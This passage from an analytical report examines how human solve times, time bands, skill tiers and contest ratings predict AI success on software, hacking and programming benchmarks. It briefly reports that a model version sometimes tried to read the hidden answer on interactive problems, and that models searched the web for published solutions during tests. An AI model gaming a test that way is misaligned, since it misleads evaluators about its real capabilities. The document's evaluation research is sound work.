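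The eightfold error on the shortest software fixes arises partly because Kwa and colleagues used the geometric midpoint of 1 and 15 minutes as the estimate for the whole band. But three of the four fixes took longer than 15 minutes, so the band was also wrong for them. One cause may be that experts imagine only the fix and leave out the time spent reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. In METR's recordings of people working on its own tasks, these activities took between a quarter and three quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. Leaving them out matters much less on a two-hour task.

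The low estimates for short fixes probably explain why weak models' time horizons differ most between the two sets of tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a 50% time horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, a nearly eightfold difference. The stronger o1 had horizons of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified.

METR has hardly any measured human times for its longest tasks, so it is hard to judge how impressive recent results on them are. Cotra reports that, of 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably.

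### Time bands in SWE-bench Verified

The SWE-bench Verified estimates come from 93 developers whom OpenAI recruited to screen 1,699 bug fixes and other changes to open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers labelled each task. They estimated how long a developer would need to decide on a solution and write it, assuming a clear description and fair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests would reject correct solutions. It then kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random. Even so, only 45 of the final 500 tasks have estimates above an hour.

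OpenAI released the annotations but did not report in its announcement how often the three developers chose the same band. Brand and Denain (2025) provide an indirect check on the ratings in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*. The original fixes changed an average of 5 lines of code in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour band. Longer bands therefore had larger fixes on average, but size isn't quite the same as difficulty, because a programmer can spend hours finding a fault that takes one line to correct.

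The bands put tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty for earlier AI systems. *BRIDGE* estimated how hard each fix was for AI from the results of more than a hundred agents, and the typical difficulty rose from each band to the next. When OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it. Anthropic later reported 49% for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when no model had yet passed 50%.

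By 2026 this order had largely disappeared, as results from Vals AI, which runs benchmarks on many models, show.

| Model | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | Over 4 hours (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 96% | 93% | 100% |

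Claude Opus 5 did worst on the fixes estimated to take one to four hours, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all of those and failed only shorter ones. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because that band has 42 tasks and a single failure changes the score by more than two percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 20 fixes, only one of which was estimated to take more than an hour.

Faulty tasks probably account for many of the remaining failures. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the fixes that the five best agents of mid-2025 had all failed, and judged 14 of them invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark is faulty. The leading models now fail only 3% to 4%, so they pass some tasks that Brand and Denain would probably reject. Brand and Denain were deliberately strict, and models may remember fixes from public code seen in training. The remaining failures have little to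 do with how long the work takes a person. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, as Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* discusses.

Converting such high scores into time horizons gives unstable results. A commenter on the forum post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* did this with task times derived from the dates of code changes. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% gave a 50% horizon of 6 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% gave 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because the result depends on the highest score a perfect system could reach, which nobody knows. The annotators estimated that only three tasks in the benchmark take more than four hours.

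### Skill tiers in security tests

Security testers often grade a task by the kind of person who could do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used levels from apprentice to expert. OpenAI has sorted hacking challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional tiers.

Such tiers are easy for policymakers to understand, but they are coarse. A contest's level describes its usual entrants, so a hard challenge for school pupils may be harder than an easy one for professionals. If the average difficulties of two neighbouring tiers differ by one standard deviation of the difficulty within each tier, a random task from the higher tier is harder than a random task from the lower one only about 76% of the time. Averages over many tasks would still show the tiers in the right order.

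Tiers based on experience also mix two kinds of difficulty. A task may need an expert because it requires either a long chain of reasoning or obscure knowledge. Language models learn a great deal of technical knowledge in training, so tasks that require obscure knowledge may be much easier for them than the tier suggests.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives some evidence on how models progress through such grades. Irregular, a security company, keeps its challenges private so that models cannot have seen them in training. Each challenge tests one basic skill, such as analysing a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a compiled program. Over 18 months, models improved steadily on both the easy and the medium challenges. As with the rising tide in the MIT survey, models may therefore succeed on medium challenges soon after they succeed on easy ones.

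### Security time horizons

Several groups have applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking, mostly with estimated human times. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five benchmarks with tasks that would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months.

A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, followed in 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that ten professional security experts took part. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, the 50% horizon was 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex.

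AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and used expert estimates for the rest. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, and the longest takes 12 hours.

| Study | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
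| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |

The recent doubling times are fairly similar, but the horizons differ widely. The reported horizon rose from 6 minutes in Peters's study to 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released about eight months later, which is a factor of 32. At Lyptus's recent rate, horizons would grow by a factor of less than three in eight months. Differences in the tasks, the human times and how the models were run probably account for most of the remaining factor of about 12.

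Peters (2025) suggests in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* that the early horizons were so short partly because the estimates relied mainly on first-solve times from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. These times reflect the fastest team in a contest, and if they are too short, every estimate based on them will be too. Peters also lists the use of single-shot tests as a limitation. Errors that change all the human times by the same factor don't affect the doubling time, so studies can agree on the rate of progress and still disagree widely about how long the horizons are.

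Even the growth rate is uncertain. AISI estimated in November that horizons doubled every 8 months, but by February its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Horizons grow almost threefold a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends.

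The test also had too few hard tasks for those two models. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task. AISI keeps that limit for its horizon estimates partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do with a larger token budget.

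AISI also runs two longer exercises in which a model attacks a small simulated company network with no active defenders. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Success was less reliable on these attacks than on the self-contained tasks, even though AISI allowed far more tokens for the attacks. But a tester who waited for a model to master the longest self-contained tasks would have had little time to prepare, because the same generation of models could already complete both attacks.

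### Inferring human time from AI results

*BRIDGE*, released in February 2026, uses the results of AI systems instead of expert judgment. It starts with a table of which systems solved which tasks, with results in about half of the cells. The tasks came from METR's collection, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GDPval (office work). An item response model then estimated each system's ability and each task's difficulty for AI.

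The developers converted difficulty into hours using METR's human times, which rise 2.26-fold with each unit of AI difficulty. If one task takes a person an hour, a task one unit harder should take 2 hours 16 minutes, and a task three units harder about 11.5 hours. The same conversion gives a predicted human time for every task in other benchmarks without anyone being timed.

The developers checked these predictions against human measures that they had not used in the conversion. On SWE-bench Verified, the median prediction rose with each of the annotators' time bands. On Cybench, 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the first-solve time. But the R² was only 0.45, so the predictions left much of the variation between challenges unexplained.

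Asking a language model to estimate the time from a task's description is simpler still but worked less well. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 got the general order of the Cybench challenges right but consistently overestimated how long they took. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were too similar to distinguish the longer time bands.

*BRIDGE* has a serious drawback for early warning because it can't reliably estimate the difficulty of a task that every model fails. Its Cybench comparison therefore covers only challenges that at least one model had solved. Testers most need human times for the tasks that no model has solved, and an expert can at least guess how long those would take.

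The conversion to hours is also less certain outside METR's tasks. To put two benchmarks on one scale, some systems have to attempt both. Only six of the listed systems have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and only GPT-4o has results on both METR's tasks and Cybench. No system has results on both METR's tasks and GDPval, so those two are linked only through other benchmarks. The developers found that difficulty estimates barely changed when they deleted up to 70% of the results at random, but random deletion doesn't test whether the few linking systems are typical.

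### Why BRIDGE cannot confirm METR's result

*BRIDGE* uses AI results to estimate that the 50% time horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure of seven months. The calculation also uses METR's human times, although its developers call the result independent validation. Their argument that AI difficulty is linearly related to the logarithm of human time also relies on METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially.

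The doubling time depends on how steeply human time rises with difficulty. When human time rises 2.26-fold per unit of difficulty, a doubling every six months means that the best systems gain about 1.7 units of ability a year. If METR's human times had instead risen 5.1-fold per unit, the same AI results would have given a doubling time of three months. *BRIDGE* adds evidence that ability has grown steadily across several benchmarks, but the hours attached to that growth come from METR.

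The predicted times also cannot show that human time predicts AI success, because *BRIDGE* gives long times to tasks that AI systems tend to fail and short times to tasks they tend to solve. Success would therefore fall as predicted time rose even if real human time made no difference, and it made almost none in the MIT survey of workplace tasks. The fair tests use separate human data: the fit on METR's own tasks, the SWE-bench bands and the Cybench times.

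*BRIDGE* predicts that most GDPval tasks take roughly 4 to 15 minutes, which could be misleading. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks to reflect real work. If the tasks actually take people hours, the predictions are short only because the tasks are easy for AI relative to their length, or because the AI model that graded the answers was too generous.

Kwa and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a single task, in which people and AI systems had to find a fact in a collection of documents. In a second version, the researchers gave the files and folders meaningless names and no longer said which report contained the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report name given in the instructions, found nothing because the file's name was slightly different,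 and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely. From o1's results alone, *BRIDGE* would have rated the second version as easier and predicted a shorter human time for it.

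## First-solve times in hacking competitions

First-solve times, the free alternative to timing experts, come from capture-the-flag contests. Each challenge hides a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program, website or encrypted message, and teams score points for each flag they submit. Organisers often announce the first team to solve a challenge, because being first brings prestige and sometimes extra points.

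*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. Each challenge has a script that confirms it is solvable. First-solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. Zhang and colleagues prefer this measure to the points assigned before a contest, because those points only reflect the organisers' judgment.

### The 11-minute boundary of 2024

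Zhang and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt of up to 15 steps at each task. Without hints, no model solved any of the 29 tasks with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, while eight of the other 11 tasks were solved by at least one model. Zhang and colleagues concluded that first-solve time is "a strong indicator of task difficulty for agents".

Short first-solve times did not reliably predict success. Zhang and colleagues write that most attempts at the shorter tasks succeeded, but their table of results shows 31 successes in 88 attempts, or 35%. All eight models failed three of the short tasks: Urgent, which the first team solved in 4 minutes, and Glacier Exchange and Missing Bits, which took 9 minutes each.

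The longest first-solve time among tasks that AI models could solve also rose within months. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes that test AI models, published results for OpenAI's o1. On Cybench, the American institute allowed ten attempts per task, each with up to 100 messages, and supplied more tools. o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks at least once, including one with a first-solve time of 75 minutes, but solved no task with a longer first-solve time.

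Much of this change came from the test conditions. The institute also ran the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Zhang and colleagues had tested. With more steps, the model solved a 20-minute task and a 32-minute task in all ten attempts. All five models now solved Urgent in at least seven of ten attempts. Glacier Exchange and Missing Bits stayed hard, and no model solved either in more than 40% of attempts.

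### Tasks that o1 solved out of order

The 13 tasks with first-solve times from 20 to 75 minutes include both successes and failures for o1.

| Task | Contest | First-solve time | o1, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing | Hack The Box | 20 minutes | Always solved |
| SLCG | GlacierCTF | 29 minutes | Never solved |
| Back to the Past | HKCert | 32 minutes | Always solved |
| Noisy CRC | SekaiCTF | 36 minutes | Solved once |
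| Permuted | Hack The Box | 42 minutes | Always solved |
| Network Tools | SekaiCTF | 43 minutes | Never solved |
| Labyrinth Linguist | Hack The Box | 43 minutes | Never solved |
| RPGO | GlacierCTF | 45 minutes | Never solved |
| SOP | GlacierCTF | 51 minutes | Never solved |
| MOTP | HKCert | 52 minutes | Sometimes solved |
| Failproof | SekaiCTF | 61 minutes | Never solved |
| Partial Tenacity | Hack The Box | 65 minutes | Solved three times |
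| Delulu | Hack The Box | 75 minutes | Always solved |

Over the whole benchmark, first-solve time still predicted o1's results very well. Pairing each of the 18 tasks o1 solved with each of the 22 it never solved gives 396 pairs, and the unsolved task has the longer first-solve time in 376 of them (95%). But the 20 pairs in the reverse order all come from the 13 tasks in the table. Those tasks form 42 such pairs, and first-solve time orders only 22 of them correctly, barely better than chance. Anyone choosing an alarm task faces the same problem of predicting success within a narrow range of first-solve times.

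In 18 of the 20 inversions, the two tasks come from different competitions. Labyrinth Linguist is the only task out of order within its own competition.

o1's limit in minutes also differed between contests. On Hack The Box's tasks, o1 solved one with a time of 75 minutes and failed the next, at 78. Its limit was between 36 and 43 minutes on SekaiCTF's tasks and between 9 and 29 minutes on GlacierCTF's. A tester who saw o1 solve Hack The Box's 75-minute challenge would have wrongly expected it to solve GlacierCTF's 29-minute one. First-solve times are therefore safer to compare within a contest, though each contest has too few tasks of similar length to show whether they can order close pairs.

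*Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved all 35 of the tasks Anthropic ran in all ten attempts, so the results show no first-solve time above which it fails. Even if the five tasks Anthropic left out were those with the longest first-solve times, the 35 would include one with a time of 4 hours 4 minutes. Anthropic considers the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models. AI World reports that scores for successive Claude Opus 4 models had risen through the 60s, 70s and 90s, but total scores don't show whether the models solved the tasks with shorter first-solve times first.

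### What a first-solve time measures

A first-solve time can include time when nobody was working on the challenge. Hack The Box published no first-solve times, so for each challenge Zhang and colleagues measured the time from the start of the contest to the earliest solve among the eight teams that had solved every challenge. If all eight teams left a challenge until the second hour, the first hour still counts towards its difficulty. The measure also excludes faster solves by other teams. For SekaiCTF, which released its challenges in waves, Zhang and colleagues counted from each challenge's release.

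Some of the times are little more than guesses. HKCert announced the first solves of the challenge MOTP 4 hours 52 minutes into the contest. Zhang and colleagues knew that a second wave of challenges had come out after four hours and that the organisers had labelled MOTP easy, so they assumed it was in that wave and recorded 52 minutes. If MOTP was available from the start, the correct time is more than five times as long.

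The number of teams also has a large effect. Suppose the times that teams need for a task are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of 4 hours and a log spread of 0.8. About two thirds of teams then take between 1 hour 48 minutes and 8 hours 54 minutes. If n teams all start at once, the typical first-solve time (the geometric mean over many such contests) is

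4 hours × exp(−0.8 × z)

Here z is how many standard deviations the fastest of n teams falls below the middle of the bell curve, on average. It is 1.54 for 10 teams and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Teams | Typical first-solve time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 70 minutes |
| 100 | 32 minutes |
| 1,000 | 18 minutes |
| 10,000 | 11 minutes |

The task is equally hard in every row. A challenge with an 18-minute first-solve time could therefore take a typical team four hours.

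First-solve times can rank tasks in the wrong order because the spread of solve times differs between tasks. If every task had the same spread and the same number of teams, first-solve times would all be too short by the same factor, and the ranking would be right. Suppose a second task has a median of 8 hours and a log spread of 1.2, perhaps because a few specialists recognise the problem immediately. With 1,000 teams, its typical first-solve time is about 10 minutes. A typical team takes twice as long on it as on the first task, but its first-solve time is only about half as long.

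When the fastest team solves a problem much sooner than the typical team, the reason for the gap determines which time better predicts the problem's difficulty for AI. If the fastest team had specialists who recognised the problem, a model that has read many published solutions may recognise it too, in which case the fastest time is the better guide. If the fastest team was lucky, the typical team's time is more informative.

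Team size and strategy also add noise to first-solve times. Team members can split up across several challenges or all work on one, and teams may put off an easy challenge for hours because it looks unpleasant. US AISI and UK AISI call contest performance a rough and noisy proxy for difficulty for humans, and suggest timing people under controlled conditions instead.

### Peters's security time horizons

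Peters's 2025 study, which found a six-minute time horizon for hacking, used first-solve times as the human duration for many of its tasks. It combined two sets of short command-line tasks with three sets of contest challenges, one each for school pupils, university students and professionals. Only the professional set, Cybench, had recorded human times.

Peters, a software engineer, had hoped to collect submission times from the other contests, but most of their websites were gone or inaccessible. For most tasks, Peters instead estimated times for a few by hand, had Claude 4 Opus estimate more, reviewed the results and repeated the process. For the school and university challenges, the estimates used Cybench tasks and their first-solve times as reference points.

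The resulting human times predicted success reasonably well. The logistic curves had a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.25 to 0.40, far above the comparable figure in the MIT survey of office work. But a good fit is easier to get when task lengths vary so widely. The result may also be partly circular, because a language model that helps estimate human times may assign longer times to tasks that are hard for language models.

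The six-minute horizon was about a tenth of the horizon METR had found for software. A reader of the study objected that the fastest team's time isn't comparable with METR's human times, and Peters agreed that this "could be a significant contributor" to the gap.

In the lognormal example, the median team takes about 3 times as long as the fastest of 10 and 13 times as long as the fastest of 1,000, so this effect could account for the whole tenfold gap. Limits on tool calls probably also contributed. Peters allowed each model at most 15 or 25 calls per contest challenge, and the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench show how much a tight limit can lower results. Contamination would have raised results, since many of the tasks were probably in the models' training data. Peters also found models searching the web for published solutions, and then restricted their access.

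Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, show how much the measure of human time affects the horizon. They calculated a horizon from Cyber Apocalypse, a Hack The Box contest held in March 2025, using the median time from first opening a challenge's files to submitting the flag, which excluded time spent on other challenges. The horizon was about one hour, ten times as long as Peters's, although the contest took place a few months before Peters's study. Counting a larger or smaller share of the top teams as experts didn't change the horizon's order of magnitude.

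This measure is also biased, because it leaves out teams that opened a challenge but never solved it. The two studies also used different agents and challenges, so timing alone doesn't explain the tenfold difference between them. Peters later helped form Lyptus Research, which produced the 2026 study of security horizons, as Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*.

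### AI teams in live contests

Live contests allow a more direct comparison, because AI systems and people attempt the same new challenges at the same time. Hack The Box and Palisade Research, the group behind Petrov and Volkov's study, held one in March 2025 with 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Palisade had aimed for a difficulty at which its earlier agent would solve about half of the challenges, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19.

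All the AI teams failed the remaining challenge. Anthropic, which had entered Claude, reports that this challenge also had the lowest solve rate among the human teams, at about 14%. If AI failures were unrelated to human difficulty, the AI teams' one shared failure would fall on the challenge humans solved least often only one time in twenty. The result supports the idea that challenges have the same order of difficulty for AI and humans, but the other 19 can't be ranked this way because the best agents solved them all.

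A week later, some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, where the best solved 20 of 62 challenges. Palisade's version of Claude Code, which had solved 19 of 20 in the first contest, solved five. Petrov and Volkov explain that their software wasn't designed to interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. People could interact with those machines, so measures of human difficulty could not have predicted these failures.

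Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025, five of them capture-the-flag contests.

| Contest | Intended entrants | Challenges Claude solved |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | School pupils | 32 of 41 |
| AI vs Human | Open to all | 19 of 20 |
| Airbnb | Technology companies, by invitation | 15 of 30 |
| PlaidCTF | Experts | 0 |
| DEF CON qualifier | Leading experts | 0 |

Contests that are hard for people were broadly hard for Claude too. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, as did about 70% of the teams. Skill tiers are only a rough guide to difficulty, though, and Claude did better in the open contest than in the one for school pupils, which included some expert-level challenges.

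Claude's early speed was a poor predictor of how many challenges it would eventually solve. At the Airbnb contest it solved 13 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more in the next two days, and it finished 39th. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by an agent's developers, describes a similar pattern at a contest on industrial systems. The agent was briefly in first place after seven to eight hours, stopped making progress after about 20 hours and finished sixth. One of the two hardest challenges it missed was not solved by any team. Both agents seem to have quickly solved what they could and gained little from the remaining time, which is consistent with the view that a single hard step causes many failures.

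Claude's other two competitions involved defending a network. In one, a server showed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in. A person would hardly have noticed this obstacle, but the text pictures of fish filled Claude's working memory, and Claude lost track of its attempt to log in.

In November 2025, Hack The Box held a much larger comparison called NeuroGrid, with 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on 958 human teams and 120 teams of AI agents working under human oversight. The AI teams completed significantly more challenges on average, but the best human team solved more than the best AI team, according to *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, also from Help Net Security. The average of hundreds of teams of mixed ability is thus much easier to beat than the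 best team, just as a median time is much longer than a first-solve time.

### Human times after teams adopted AI

By 2026, many contest results reflected the use of AI as well as human skill. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest with easy to medium challenges. Only the winning team came close to solving everything in 2025, but 16 teams did in 2026, when every challenge had at least 25 solves. The top ten teams in 2026 had automated the whole process, and most challenges were solved within minutes of release. The writer, who had placed fifth competing alone in 2025, estimated that the same effort without AI would have placed about 75th in 2026.

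A first-solve time from such a contest mostly measures how quickly the best AI system solved the challenge. Using it as a measure of human solve time would make AI success look far more predictable than it is, because it would compare AI results with other AI results.

Help Net Security reports that at one annual contest, half of all solves came within the first 26 hours in 2024 and within the first 13.8 hours in 2026. The number of teams that solved everything rose from 2 to 15. The organisers had also changed the challenges, and different teams took part, so AI may not be responsible for the whole shift.

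When Include Security wrote about the elite contests DEF CON and hxp, AI still could not solve most of their challenges without human help. Members of a leading team said the challenges AI could not solve tended to require guesswork, involve types of cipher with few published solutions, or depend on poorly documented software. A shortage of published examples can make a challenge hard for AI without making it equally hard for a person, so first-solve time may not fully reflect how hard these challenges are for AI.

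Older contests avoid AI-assisted teams, but their solutions have been public for years and models may have been trained on them. A tester who wants both new challenges and human solve times must now pay people to solve the challenges without AI.

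## Problem ratings in programming contests

A first-solve time depends on one fast team, whereas problem ratings in programming contests draw on the results of everyone who took part. Codeforces, the best-known site for such contests, sets puzzles that contestants solve by writing short programs, and it runs each program on hidden tests. Contestants and problems have ratings on the same scale, and a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own:

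P = 1 / (1 + 10^((problem − solver) / 400))

This is the logistic curve in the form used for chess ratings. Every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a contestant rated 2400 has these chances:

| Problem rating | Chance of solving it |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 91% |
| 2400 | 50% |
| 2800 | 9% |

### From contest results to ratings

In *Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems* (2016), Codeforces users chenmark and yj12 described an early version of the calculation. Suppose ten people rated 2000 enter a contest. If five solve a problem, its rating is 2000. If nine solve it, the odds of success are 9 to 1, so its rating is 400 × log₁₀ 9 ≈ 382 points lower, or 1618. When contestants have different ratings, the problem gets the rating at which the formula's expected number of solvers equals the actual number.

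The calculation gives no finite rating for a problem that everyone or no one solves. Codeforces limits its ratings to between 800 and 3500, and its founder, MikeMirzayanov, doubts that they are very reliable near either end.

Ratings also depend on which problems people try. MikeMirzayanov revised the site's formula in 2020 because the harder problems in contests for weaker programmers were rated too high. Strong programmers who joined unofficially often skipped those problems, and the formula had counted each skipped problem as a failure. One user complained that the problem Monsters and Potions was rated 2500 only because nobody wanted to read its long description, and thought 1500 was about right. A contestant rated 2100 would have a 9% chance of solving a problem rated 2500 and a 97% chance of solving one rated 1500.

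Time pressure has a similar effect. One problem came after six others in its contest and nobody solved it then, but about 130 people have solved it since. An AI system that attempts each problem separately avoids both difficulties, so it may find such problems much easier than their ratings suggest.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, tested 20 AI models on problems from Codeforces and other leading contests. They classed problems rated up to 2000 as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and those above 3000 as hard. They rated each model by fitting the Codeforces rating formula to its successes and failures. The models had one attempt per problem and could not run their programs before submitting them.

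Every model had a higher success rate on easier bands than on harder ones, except for ties at zero. The table below tests the formula by comparing the models' results with the success rates it predicts from their ratings, assuming that problems are spread evenly within each band.

| Model | Rating | Easy: predicted | Easy: actual | Medium: predicted | Medium: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 2116 | 94% | 83% | 19% | 54% |
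| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1992 | 90% | 70% | 12% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 1777 | 78% | 77% | 4% | 17% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1442 | 53% | 56% | 1% | 10% |

All four models solved more medium problems than predicted, and the two strongest solved fewer easy problems than predicted. Their success therefore falls more gradually with problem rating than a human contestant's would. An uneven spread of ratings within each band could explain some of this, but to account for o4-mini-high's results on medium problems, the typical medium problem would need a rating of about 2090, near the bottom of the band.

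Every model scored 0% on the hard problems, which Zheng and colleagues present as evidence of a large gap between AI and the best human programmers. The gap was real, but a score of 0% is little help in estimating its size. The formula gives a person with o4-mini-high's rating about a 0.2% chance of solving a typical hard problem. Even someone who could solve half of the medium problems would solve only about 2% of the hard ones.

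### Problem types that are easier or harder for AI

Differences between problem types probably explain much of the gradual decline. Zheng and colleagues found that people perform fairly consistently across types, while AI models' performance varies widely from type to type. The table shows o4-mini-high's rating on several types and what the formula predicts from each rating for a problem rated 2200.

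| Problem type | o4-mini-high's rating | Predicted success at 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| Segment tree | 2495 | 85% |
| All types | 2116 | 38% |
| Two pointers | 1923 | 17% |
| Interactive | about 1500 | 2% |

A segment tree is a way of storing a list so that a program can quickly answer questions about any stretch of it. People must remember its long, standard code and type it without mistakes, but that code appears many times in models' training data. The two pointers technique moves two markers along a list. In an interactive problem, the program must find the answer by exchanging messages with the judge's program.

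Models also did badly on problems that depend on a single insight. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players take turns repainting coloured cells. The solver has to notice that a table of winning positions repeats every 34 entries. The program then takes about twenty lines. Most models' ratings fell below 1500 on game theory and on other problem types that usually require such an insight.

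The models' mistakes fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by similarly rated people. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms but 25 fewer in turning them into code. Its weakness on interactive problems may have a different cause, because a version of the model sometimes gave up on these within a minute or tried to read the hidden answer.

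o4-mini-high had the same chance of solving a segment-tree problem rated 2495 as a two-pointers problem rated 1923. A tester who wants an easier problem to warn that a model may soon solve a harder one could therefore choose poorly by relying on ratings alone. Success on the easier problem is a more reliable warning if both problems require the same kind of thinking.

### Repeated attempts and newer problems

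A model's rating also depends on how many attempts it gets. o4-mini-medium's rating rose from 1793 with one attempt per problem to 2334 with ten, although it still solved no hard problems. The problem types with the largest gains included game theory and others in which a model can sometimes guess the key idea correctly.

OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini when it had several attempts and could run code. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to running code, which lets a model fix errors and check its answers against a slow but simple program. Human contestants can also test their programs and resubmit after a failure, so a single untested attempt is a stricter standard than the one used to set the problem ratings.

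Zheng and colleagues collected problems as contests took place to limit the risk that models had seen solutions in training. However, OpenAI released o4-mini-high after they had assembled the collection, though it says the model's training data ends in May 2024.

The models' ratings fell sharply on the most recent contests. o4-mini-high dropped from above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that contest organisers had begun writing problems that AI does badly on to discourage cheating, or that the style of problems had changed for other reasons. If organisers are writing such problems, a new problem will be harder for AI than an old one with the same rating. Undetected cheating with AI lowers the ratings of problems that AI solves easily, just as AI-assisted teams shorten first-solve times in hacking contests.

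### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

In September 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI attempted the 12 new problems from the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). The 139 university teams in the contest had five hours to solve them, and the final scoreboard lists their results (ICPC, 2025).

| Problem | Teams that solved it | First solve | Submissions by all teams |
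|---|---|---|---|
| D | 138 | 14 minutes | 170 |
| L | 138 | 6 minutes | 193 |
| F | 135 | 17 minutes | 273 |
| I | 135 | 23 minutes | 211 |
| J | 128 | 35 minutes | 287 |
| K | 72 | 69 minutes | 154 |
| H | 66 | 71 minutes | 278 |
| A | 45 | 73 minutes | 130 |
| E | 20 | 113 minutes | 74 |
| B | 8 | 53 minutes | 72 |
| G | 2 | 270 minutes | 31 |
| C | 0 | – | 4 |

*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Google's system, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten problems and would have finished second among the university teams. It solved eight of the ten within 45 minutes, by which time the teams together had solved five different problems.

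Gemini took less than half an hour to solve problem C, which no university team solved. The task was to set the valves in a network of ducts so that a group of reservoirs filled as quickly as possible. Gemini used the minimax theorem, a standard result from game theory, to turn this into a search for weights, one for each reservoir. The main obstacle may have been knowing the theorem and seeing that it applied. If so, C resembles the knowledge-heavy problems on which models did well in LiveCodeBench Pro.

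At least one university team solved each of the two problems that Gemini missed, so each forms an inversion with C. A tester who relied on either problem to signal that Gemini could solve C would have had no warning. The solve rate may still have ordered the other pairs correctly. If the two missed problems were G and B, it would correctly order 18 of the 20 pairs of one solved and one missed problem.

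C may also be less difficult for people than its solve rate of zero implies. Only four teams submitted anything for it, once each, while H received 278 submissions. Teams can see which problems others are solving and tend to work on those. In the solve rate, a capable team that never tried C counts the same as one that tried and failed.

The choice of human measure can change a problem's difficulty ranking. Of the 11 solved problems, Problem B is the second hardest by number of teams that solved it but only the sixth hardest by first-solve time, even though the two measures have a rank correlation of 0.90 across these problems.

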